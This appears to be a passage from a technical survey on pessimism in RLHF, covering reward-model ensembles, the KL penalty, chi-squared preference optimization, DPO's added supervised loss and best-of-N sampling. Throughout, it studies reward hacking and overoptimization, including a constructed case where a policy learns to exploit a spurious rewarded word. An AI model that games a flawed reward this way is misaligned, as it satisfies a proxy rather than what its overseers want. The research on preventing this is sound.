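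In 2025 Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model itself to give pessimistic scores, so the policy needs no separate penalty. In work from 2026 that Hahami and colleagues cite, the system sends an answer to a stronger language model for judgement when the reward model's score is uncertain. This gathers new information about the answer instead of lowering its score. Other researchers apply uncertainty penalties only when choosing among finished answers, or replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty that reacts more strongly to rare answers.

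The 2023 experiments are old and used reward models that are small by current standards, but the choice among ensemble rules remains unsettled. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues described these rules as heuristics with little guidance about which to prefer.

### When the labels reward the wrong feature

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested WARM on an extreme case of shared error. They deliberately built a policy whose better answers tended to contain an irrelevant word, "AI". A language model annotator ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. It had no preference for the word, but the answers it preferred usually contained it, so reward models trained on these rankings learned to reward both quality and the word.

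Under PPO with WARM, the share of answers containing the word rose to 100%, faster than with either of the other two robust reward models in the test. Those two held the share to at most 59% and 67%, but their policies beat the starting policy only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for WARM. As Hahm and colleagues acknowledge, it is an open question whether ordinary training links quality this tightly to an unwanted trait.

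Averaging couldn't have helped here, because every reward model learned from rankings with the same flaw. A penalty on disagreement would probably have failed for the same reason. Even the ideal pessimism of the theorems might not have helped. Good answers without the word are rare in the data, while good answers with it are common, so a correct margin would be wider for those without it, and a pessimistic learner would favour the answers with the word.

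The guarantee would still hold, since it concerns only the quality that the annotators were judging, and the word does not lower that quality. Pessimism protects a learner from mistaking noise for quality. To remove a trait that always accompanies quality in the data, developers need comparisons that separate the two, such as pairs of equally good answers where only one has the trait.

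## Pessimism and the KL penalty

Almost every RLHF recipe includes a KL penalty, which resembles pessimism because it discourages answers that are rare under the reference policy and so usually rare in the comparisons too. But to work as pessimism, a penalty must also grow at least as fast as the reward model's likely error, and the KL penalty, which its inventors introduced for other purposes, doesn't.

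### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty comes from a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes its reward while staying close to some prior behaviour. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on melodies to predict the next note and kept a frozen copy of it. They then trained another copy to follow rules of music theory, while penalizing its KL divergence from the frozen one. The penalty was meant to preserve what the network had learned from real melodies and to keep its output varied. They also remarked that designers often can't fully trust a hand-written reward.

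Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used the penalty to learn offline from a fixed set of conversations between people and more than 40 chatbots. The penalty pushed the learner back toward words that were likely to be in the data, to keep it from overvaluing words that the data barely covered. This is close to the modern argument for the penalty. But they described a separate component as pessimistic, in which they ran the value network several times, each time with different units randomly switched off, and used the lowest estimate.

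Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty from this work to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They used it to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In some tasks, the penalty was also part of the task itself. When the goal was to continue a story in a given style, annotators judged only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

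*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) kept only the reasons for the KL penalty that concerned variety and the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes limiting the damage from reward errors as the penalty's main purpose. The theorems on pessimism in offline learning date from 2020 and 2021, when the penalty was already in use, so pessimism became an explanation for it only afterwards.

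### What the penalty would have to measure

Huang and colleagues checked whether the explanation holds. Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error on answer $y$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the typical size of this error (the root mean square) on answers from the reference policy. The reward model learned from such answers, so $\varepsilon$ should be small. The average error on another policy's answers satisfies

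$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{2}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]} \;=\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}}.$$

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and $C^\pi$ is the coverage coefficient, the policy's average probability ratio. It equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. (The full proof uses errors in the difference between two rewards, because comparisons reveal only differences.)

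The KL divergence gives no comparable bound. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to a kind of answer that the reference policy produces once in a million tries. Its KL divergence is about 0.08 and its coverage coefficient about 100. If the reference policy produces such answers only once in a trillion tries, the KL divergence rises to just 0.22, but the coefficient rises to 100 million. The reward model's training data almost certainly contains no answers of this kind, yet the KL penalty grows far less than the coefficient.

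A penalty of $\beta C^\pi$ does what pessimism requires. The reward model can overrate a policy by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, and for every possible value of $C^\pi$,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi} - \beta C^\pi \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

However far a policy moves, errors can therefore improve its penalized score by no more than this fixed amount. Compared with any target policy $\pi^*$, the trained policy loses at most

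$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}} + \beta C^{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The middle term is the loss from restricting the policy, and the last is the possible loss from overoptimization. The best choice of $\beta$ makes the total $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$, which is twice the margin of error on the target, as in the bandit proof of pessimism. The total doesn't depend on the coverage of other policies.

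### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues built this penalty into DPO and called the result chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. DPO gives each answer the score $\beta\log\rho$, where $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the answer's probability ratio. χPO uses

$$s(y) = \beta\,(\rho + \log\rho).$$

The extra $\rho$ comes from the chi-squared divergence. The logarithm stays because a pure chi-squared penalty can set an answer's probability to exactly zero, and DPO's algebra then can't recover the reward from the policy. The method therefore penalizes the sum of the KL and chi-squared divergences. It also clips the difference between the two scores in each pair, so that extreme ratios can't dominate.

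For rare answers the logarithm dominates, and χPO behaves much like DPO. For answers that the policy has made more likely, $\rho$ dominates. To give an answer a score of $10\beta$, DPO must make it about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while χPO must make it only 7.9 times as likely. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, compared with about $1 + R/\beta$ under the mixed penalty.

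The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy $\hat\pi$ that χPO learns from $n$ comparisons satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J$ is the true expected reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent, $V$ limits how far apart two answers' scores can be, and $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. This is a single-policy guarantee, and unlike earlier ones it doesn't need fixed features or a convex set of policies. It does need several other things:

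- The reference policy itself must have generated the answers that people compared.
- People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model. For more general preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee.
- The model must be able to represent the best policy under the mixed penalty, and training must find the best fit to the data.
- The developer must choose $\beta$ to suit $C^{\pi^*}$, which is unknown. A choice that ignores it gives a weaker bound, proportional to $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root.

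The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 7 when rewards span one point and about 22,000 when they span five. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When the gap between two responses' rewards is large, people almost always make the same choice, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. Earlier guarantees have the same factor.

The requirement about the data often fails in practice. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a popular dataset whose answers come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. A developer who trains a small model on these data can't compute how likely the original models were to produce each answer. The ratio $\rho$ then measures distance from the small model, and that distance may have little to do with how well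 the data cover an answer.

### Four answers and ten comparisons

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and four possible answers. A default answer is worth 0.5. Two answers are rare. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't told which is which. The fourth answer is common and worth 0. With $n = 10$ comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the reward model may swap the two answers' values. The table gives the policies that result from this mistake at $\beta = 0.1$.

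| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference policy | KL policy | Mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Good | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Worthless | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| **Average true reward** | | | **0.30** | **0.03** | **0.36** |

The KL policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, the default answer has $0.5 \times e^5 \approx 74$ and the bad one has $0.05 \times e^{10} \approx 1{,}101$, so the bad answer ends up with nearly all the probability. For the mixed policy, the ratio $\rho$ of each answer's new probability to its reference probability satisfies $\rho + \log\rho = (\hat r - Z)/\beta$, with $Z$ chosen so that the new probabilities sum to one.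 The bad answer's ratio is then about 5.2, compared with 18.7 under the KL penalty.

The KL policy and the mixed policy rely on the same wrong reward, but the KL policy ends up far worse than the reference policy, while the mixed policy ends up somewhat better than the reference. The KL policy also cuts the probability of the default answer from 50% to 6%, even though the data correctly rank that answer above the worthless answer.

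Careful tuning of $\beta$ removes most of the gap between the two policies here. The KL policy needs a larger $\beta$, and its true reward peaks at about 0.34 with $\beta$ near 0.56. The mixed policy's true reward peaks at about 0.37 with $\beta$ near 0.14.

More data alone wouldn't restore the gap in this example. If $\beta$ is $1/\log n$, the KL policy's shortfall from the default answer shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, which is the rate in the χPO theorem. But $\beta$ then falls very slowly and is still 0.07 at a million comparisons. On another prompt, where two equally common answers differ in reward by 0.07, the KL policy would choose the worse one about 27% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove, with a more elaborate construction, that DPO can fail at every $\beta$. Their result concerns how fast the loss falls as data grow, so it doesn't imply that a well-tuned KL penalty performs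 badly on a given dataset.

### Tests on language models

The KL penalty did poorly as a safeguard in Gao and colleagues' 2022 gold-model experiments, where it acted like early stopping. At the same distance from the starting policy, runs with the penalty had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than runs without it. Gao's team set the penalty to zero in their other PPO experiments. DPO's derivation includes the penalty, but its win rates also rise and then fall as the policy moves away from the reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao's team fitted to PPO also describes this curve for DPO and related methods.

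A stronger penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a flawed one grows as the KL penalty shrinks. But any method that keeps the policy near its starting point would have a similar effect.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

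| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With the usual DPO settings (top row), the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the margin of error. χPO has a very large advantage when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. This is useful because developers often can't tell when to stop training. Barla and colleagues note that the loss on held-out comparisons is only a loose guide to the quality of a model's answers.

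The experiment provides less evidence about why χPO works. At equal $\beta$, the χPO penalty is stronger, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference policy. A fairer test of the theory would compare the two methods at equal distances from the reference policy, or measure whether the reward is less accurate on answers with a high ratio. Without such evidence, the stronger penalty explains the results in the table about as well as a better measure of uncertainty does.

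The theorem's guarantee may also be weak for policies that move as far from the reference policy as those in practice. The coverage coefficient is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 8 in one of their experiments. At that divergence, the coefficient is at least 2,981, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound allows the reward error to be at least 55 times its size on the reference policy's answers. The true error may be far smaller, since a reward model can generalize from one answer to similar ones, which the bound does not take into account.

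Later experiments tested related methods on larger models. Barla and colleagues found that their pessimistic method, PEPO, consistently improved on DPO in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. PEPO trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and bases each answer's probability on the lowest that any of them assigns it. Its proof doesn't require knowing which models wrote the answers, but it covers only a finite table of prompts and answers. Kim, Bae and colleagues tested other divergences in DPO on a dialogue model of 2.8 billion parameters in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025), and found that these variants involved a tradeoff between win rate and the variety of answers. Theorists have also extended χPO's guarantee, for example to private or corrupted labels in *SquareχPO* (2025).

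The rationale for pessimism carries over to χPO in theory, where the penalty has the same role as the margin in the original proofs. This rationale remains mostly untested on language models because the summarization experiment measured win rates rather than errors in the reward.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that a stronger penalty can backfire. It found that DPO models trained with a higher $\beta$ suffered more reward hacking in later online training, and attributed this to a loss of variety in their answers. But it tested only three values of $\beta$, measured nearly the same variety in all three models, and gave a proof sketch that implies variety should increase with $\beta$.

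### When a few errors are enormous

Kwa and colleagues found that the KL penalty has a different weakness, which depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. They write the learned reward as the true value plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the errors have a heavy tail and the true values don't, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and a KL divergence close to zero, but are no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

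Suppose the chance that an answer from the reference policy has an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. If a policy shifts $10/t$ of its probability onto those answers and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, the average learned reward rises by about 10 or more. For $t = 1{,}000$, the policy uses such answers 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. For $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it uses them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The learned reward rises by at least as much, but the penalty is almost zero. If the chance of an error above $t$ were instead $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the divergence would approach 10 as $t$ grows, and the penalty would still constrain the policy.

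A chi-squared penalty would rule out this policy because the policy's coverage coefficient is about 100,000 in the first case and 100 million in the second. More generally, the bound $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$ protects against heavy tails as long as the errors on the reference policy's answers have a finite variance. With even heavier tails, $\varepsilon$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

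Kwa and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for light-tailed error. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model followed a roughly normal curve, which has light tails. Scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked light-tailed for the smaller model and were ambiguous for the larger one. They also searched for inputs that the larger model scores too highly, and found only modest gains on extremely improbable text. A policy that used the best such input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

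Current reward models therefore probably don't have this problem, though light tails in the total reward only suggest that the error is also light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues add that only some high-scoring policies are disastrous, and ordinary training may not find them. Capping the reward would also rule them out. But their reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which they consider unlikely in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

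### What the penalty does even with a perfect reward

Much of the penalty's value may be unrelated to reward errors. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, consider a reward that captures human preferences perfectly. Without a penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer. That is fine for a robot choosing a move, but a language model that writes the same story every time is less useful. In practice, this collapse makes text repetitive and less fluent. More accurate rewards wouldn't prevent it, because maximizing expected reward doesn't favor variety.

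Adding the penalty changes the target. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy for the penalized objective, which is the reference policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled by a total $Z$. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is constant, so maximizing the objective means matching $\pi^*$ as closely as possible. $\pi^*$ has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. The policy should spread its probability over many good answers, giving more to those that have a higher reward and were more probable under the reference policy. Korbak and colleagues point out that other methods that match a target distribution without maximizing a reward also work well, whereas maximizing reward without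 the KL penalty leads to collapse. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution.

This is a good reason to use the KL penalty, and it fits the original motives of 2016 better than pessimism does. But it does not protect against a wrong reward. In the example with four answers, the policy that gives the bad answer 94% of the time is exactly the correct Bayesian update for the learned reward at $\beta = 0.1$, because the calculation treats the reward as reliable evidence and does not account for uncertainty about it. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view gives little guidance on how to choose settings such as $\beta$.

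### Why some reasoning recipes drop it

The case for the KL penalty is weaker when the reward is dependable, as in training on verifiable problems such as mathematics and code. A program that checks answers stays accurate however far the policy moves, so the penalty has little to guard against. It can also get in the way, because this training aims to produce long chains of reasoning that the starting model would rarely write, and penalizing distance from a fixed reference discourages them.

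Variety still matters, because a policy that always attempts a problem the same way can't discover a better way. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral AI's first reasoning model, considers the KL penalty only as a means of preserving variety. The developers tried a penalty that measured distance from a moving average of the model's recent weights instead of a fixed reference, but found it simpler to adjust the upper clipping limit in PPO's update rule. This limit controls how much a single update can raise a token's probability, so a higher limit lets unlikely tokens become more probable faster and helps keep the output varied.

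They also tried rewarding variety directly with an entropy bonus, a standard addition to PPO. With the same coefficient, variety still fell when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, but grew uncontrollably when they trained it on mathematics and code. Raising the clipping limit worked in both cases. In this setting, the KL penalty no longer served as a safeguard, and the clipping limit, a simpler control, had replaced it as a source of variety.

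## Pessimism and the supervised loss added to DPO

Many developers who train with DPO add the ordinary likelihood loss from supervised fine-tuning, which pushes up the probability of the preferred answer in each pair. They adopted it to fix a practical fault in DPO. Theorists later derived the same term from pessimism, but their derivation relies on an assumption that language models don't meet.

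### How DPO can make good answers rarer

DPO's loss depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. Suppose training cuts the preferred answer's probability to a tenth of its original value and the rejected answer's to a thousandth. The loss falls as much as if the preferred answer had become 100 times as likely and the rejected one had stayed the same. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may not appear in the data.

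Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved that a policy reaches the lowest possible DPO loss if it never gives a rejected answer and gives each preferred answer some probability above zero, however small. The proof assumes that no answer appears in more than one preference pair and that the model can set each answer's probability separately. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but doesn't rule it out.

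In an example from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the data consist of one comparison, in which A beat B. Any policy that sometimes answers A and never answers B minimizes the DPO loss. One such policy chooses A and C equally often and has an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference policy. Adding a likelihood term on A to the loss leaves only one minimizer, the policy that always answers A.

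The problem is worst when the two answers in a pair are nearly alike. Fisch and colleagues show this in a toy model that ignores word order. Suppose the preferred answer is "the answer is seven" and the rejected one is "the answer is nine". DPO raises the score of "seven", lowers that of "nine" and leaves the scores of the shared words unchanged. As training continues, "seven" takes probability from every other word, until the policy gives "seven seven seven seven" a higher probability than the preferred answer.

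### A fix that came before its theory

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, ran into this problem while training Llama 2, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, to solve reasoning problems. For each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, the model wrote 30 solutions. The researchers paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't, and minimized

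$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred solution. They tried four values of $\alpha$ and settled on 1. The table shows the accuracy after one round of training, on this task (GSM8K) and two others.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | DPO | DPO with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 61.8 | 73.1 |
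| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 77.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.5 | 12.4 | 17.7 |

On GSM8K, the preferred solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the added supervised term. Fine-tuning on the preferred solutions first and then running plain DPO reached only 60.3% accuracy, so the term has to be used during preference training. Supervised training on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2%, but it made the wrong solutions more likely too. After three more rounds with the combined loss, each using new solutions from the latest model, accuracy was 81.6%.

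Pang and colleagues published in April 2024. Arka Pal and colleagues had used a similar term in February, and Jiwoo Hong and colleagues in March. Liu and colleagues derived the term from pessimism in May, after all three methods had been published. They acknowledge Pal's and Hong's methods and say that nobody had yet explained in theory why the term helps.

In July 2024, Meta's developers reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that they had also added the supervised loss to DPO, with a weight of 0.2 and DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1. They wanted to preserve the model's formatting and keep preferred answers from becoming less likely, and they cited Pang's and Pal's teams. They also excluded special formatting tokens from the DPO loss. Because these tokens appear in both answers of a pair, the loss pushes their probabilities up and down at once, and the developers suspected that this was making the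 model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

The supervised loss term remains in use. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters that grades other models' answers, was trained with the term at a weight of 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes it as a standard technique and gives a setting for it in the open-source training library TRL. The stated reason is that a model must learn to write good reasoning as well as to tell it from bad. These examples don't show how common the term is among the largest developers.

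### An adversary that chooses the reward

Liu and colleagues start from a game in which an adversary chooses the reward:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual reward model loss, which is high when $r$ fits the recorded choices badly. The adversary chooses $r$ to make the policy look bad, but the loss penalizes a poor fit. When $\eta$ is close to zero, the adversary has to stay near the best-fitting reward, and a larger $\eta$ allows more pessimistic choices. The formula compares the policy with a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because only differences between rewards can be learned from the data. Without the baseline, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount without increasing the loss.

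The policy that wins this game has a single-policy guarantee. Its shortfall relative to any target policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the number of comparisons $N$, and also depends on how well the data cover the target and the baseline. The proof allows neural reward models, as long as one of them matches the true reward. But solving the game directly is impractical, because the developer would have to find the worst reward for every policy under consideration.

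Liu and colleagues therefore exchange the max and the min, so that the adversary commits to a reward first and the policy responds. The best response to a fixed $r$ is the policy $\pi_r$ from DPO's derivation, whose expected reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. This leaves

$$\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)]\Big] + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

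DPO's identity says that $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$. Substituting it cancels $\log Z_r$ and turns $\mathcal{L}(r)$ into the DPO loss. Apart from a constant, the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\;\Big\{-\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

The first term is a supervised loss on answers from the baseline policy, with weight $\eta\beta$. If the baseline is the distribution of preferred answers in the data, this is the loss developers were already using, apart from the division by length. The adversary makes the policy score poorly by raising the rewards of baseline answers relative to all others, and the policy's best response is to give those answers more often.

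The supervised term doesn't itself measure how little data there is for a given kind of answer. If the baseline is the reference policy, the term equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant, which is the usual penalty with the two policies reversed. For a policy that gives 1% of its probability to a very rare kind of answer, this divergence is about 0.01 whether the reference policy produces such answers once in a million tries or once in a trillion. The pessimism has to come from the adversary's choice among rewards that fit the data, so it depends on whether the exchange is valid.

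### What the exchange requires

In the original game, the policy must do reasonably well under every plausible reward. After the exchange, it only has to do well under one reward. The two versions have the same solution if the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition.) Rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features satisfy this. Neural networks generally don't, because a network of the same size usually can't reproduce the average of two networks' outputs. For policies, convexity would require that any two language models have a third whose answer probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of theirs.

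Huang and colleagues proved that the guarantee can fail without convexity. Their counterexample includes the four-answer prompt from the previous section, where the data may contain neither of the two rare answers. The model can represent only two rewards, which differ on which rare answer is the good one. The supervised term can't separate these rewards, since the reference policy gives both rare answers the same probability. The method may then choose the wrong reward, whatever weight the term has. With the settings used there, this gives the same policy as the KL penalty alone, whose average true reward was only 0.03.

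The original game has a much better solution. Averaging the two rewards makes each rare answer worth 0.5, the same as the default. The best policy for this average gives the default answer 83% of the time and each rare answer about 8%, for a true reward of 0.50. The supervised term would select the average reward if the model could represent it, and any convex set of rewards containing the original two would include it.

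More comparisons don't solve the problem, because the two rare answers become rarer as $n$ grows. For any $\beta$ up to $1/(2\log n)$, the method has at least a 6% chance of losing at least 1/16 of a point compared with always giving the default answer. With a larger $\beta$, the loss can still shrink as slowly as $1/\log n$, whereas chi-squared preference optimization achieves a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the same example. Huang and colleagues found the failure surprising because some online methods use the same term with its sign reversed for exploration, and that version has a guarantee that doesn't need convexity.

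The counterexample relies on an exact tie that the method breaks the wrong way. Supervising on preferred answers wouldn't break the tie, since neither rare answer is among them. But a large network can represent many reward functions between any two, and training might find one close to the average of the two. The proof therefore rules out the general guarantee but doesn't show that the term fails on real language models.

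### Tests on chat models

Liu and colleagues tested the supervised loss on two models with about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other on Gemma. They applied it to the preferred answers and kept DPO's other settings the same. GPT-4 judged the models' answers on both benchmarks in the table.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | DPO | DPO with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
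| Mistral, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 (% wins, adjusted for length) | 7.19 | 21.15 | 23.28 |
| Gemma, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0 (% wins, adjusted for length) | 8.35 | 15.36 | 15.51 |

The gains are consistent but small. On 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 chose the new method's responses over DPO's 56% of the time for the Mistral model and 54% for the Gemma model. With so few prompts, the standard error is about four percentage points, so neither result clearly differs from an even split. In a separate run with Gemma, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 45.3% with DPO to 49.9%, but one of the two science tests and one of the two coding tests showed no gain.

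The supervised loss also kept preferred answers more likely during training, which Liu and colleagues interpret as less overoptimization. But the loss directly rewards the probability of those answers, so it would have this effect whether or not it corrected errors in the reward.

Fisch and colleagues brought back an explicit reward model. They train the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for two answers matches the difference between the reward model's scores. Because these scores are finite, the loss does not push probability ratios to infinity. In the pessimistic version, the policy can match any of several plausible reward models, and a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ favours those that require less change from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues' objection about convexity applies here too. Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summarization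 datasets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, using five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. The method did about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data. Unlike ensembles that differ only in their random seeds, these reward models differed in how they treated length, a known source of error, but a developer has to know which bias to vary.

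### Does the term help because it is pessimistic?

The evidence that the supervised loss helps is strong for reasoning problems and weaker for chat. It is much less clear that pessimism is the reason. Pang and colleagues' results fit the theory, since plain DPO can assign high implicit rewards to solutions outside the data. The results fit equally well with the developers' simpler explanation that the loss keeps the model producing correct solutions while DPO trains it to avoid wrong ones. Pang and colleagues note that their pairs came from the model itself, and that the loss may not be necessary when the answers come from other models.

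A useful experiment would vary which answers the supervised loss is applied to. Liu and colleagues' theorem requires only that the data cover the baseline, so samples from the reference policy should work as well as preferred answers. Even rejected answers would meet this requirement. Atla's developers used only preferred answers because they didn't want to make poor ones more likely, which is a reason for imitation rather than pessimism. The pessimistic explanation would gain support if reference samples gave most of the benefit, while imitation would be the more likely cause if only preferred answers helped.

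The example with answers A, B and C uses a weight of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, as in Llama 3. Supervising on the preferred answer puts all the probability on whichever answer won the comparison. Supervising on the reference policy's whole distribution gives the winner 69% and the loser 21%, and leaves C at 10%. If the annotator correctly chose A, the average reward is 1 with the first method and 0.79 with the second. If the annotator mistakenly chose B, which happens 38% of the time under Bradley–Terry, the average rewards are 0.50 and 0.56. Supervising on preferred answers does better on average here, but it relies more on the label being correct, while supervising on reference samples limits the damage from a wrong label.

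Researchers could also label the data with a gold reward model and compare policies at equal distances from the reference policy. If the term works through pessimism, it should reduce how much the policy's implicit reward overrates the policy's own answers. The best weight should also fall as the data grow, because more comparisons leave fewer plausible rewards for the adversary to choose from. In the theorem, $\eta$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so at a fixed $\beta$ the weight should be about a tenth as large with a hundred times as many comparisons. If the term mainly preserves formatting and fluency, there is no obvious reason to expect this pattern.

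## Pessimism when choosing among sampled answers

The penalties on rewards and policies in the previous sections mostly act during training. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and choose among sampled answers when a prompt arrives. The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Pessimism is easier to apply faithfully at this stage than in training, because the developer can sample the policy and query the reward model as often as the budget allows.

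### Why more samples can give worse answers

A common formula gives the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy as $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, showed that this is only an upper bound. If a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely, the true divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.17 for N = 64.

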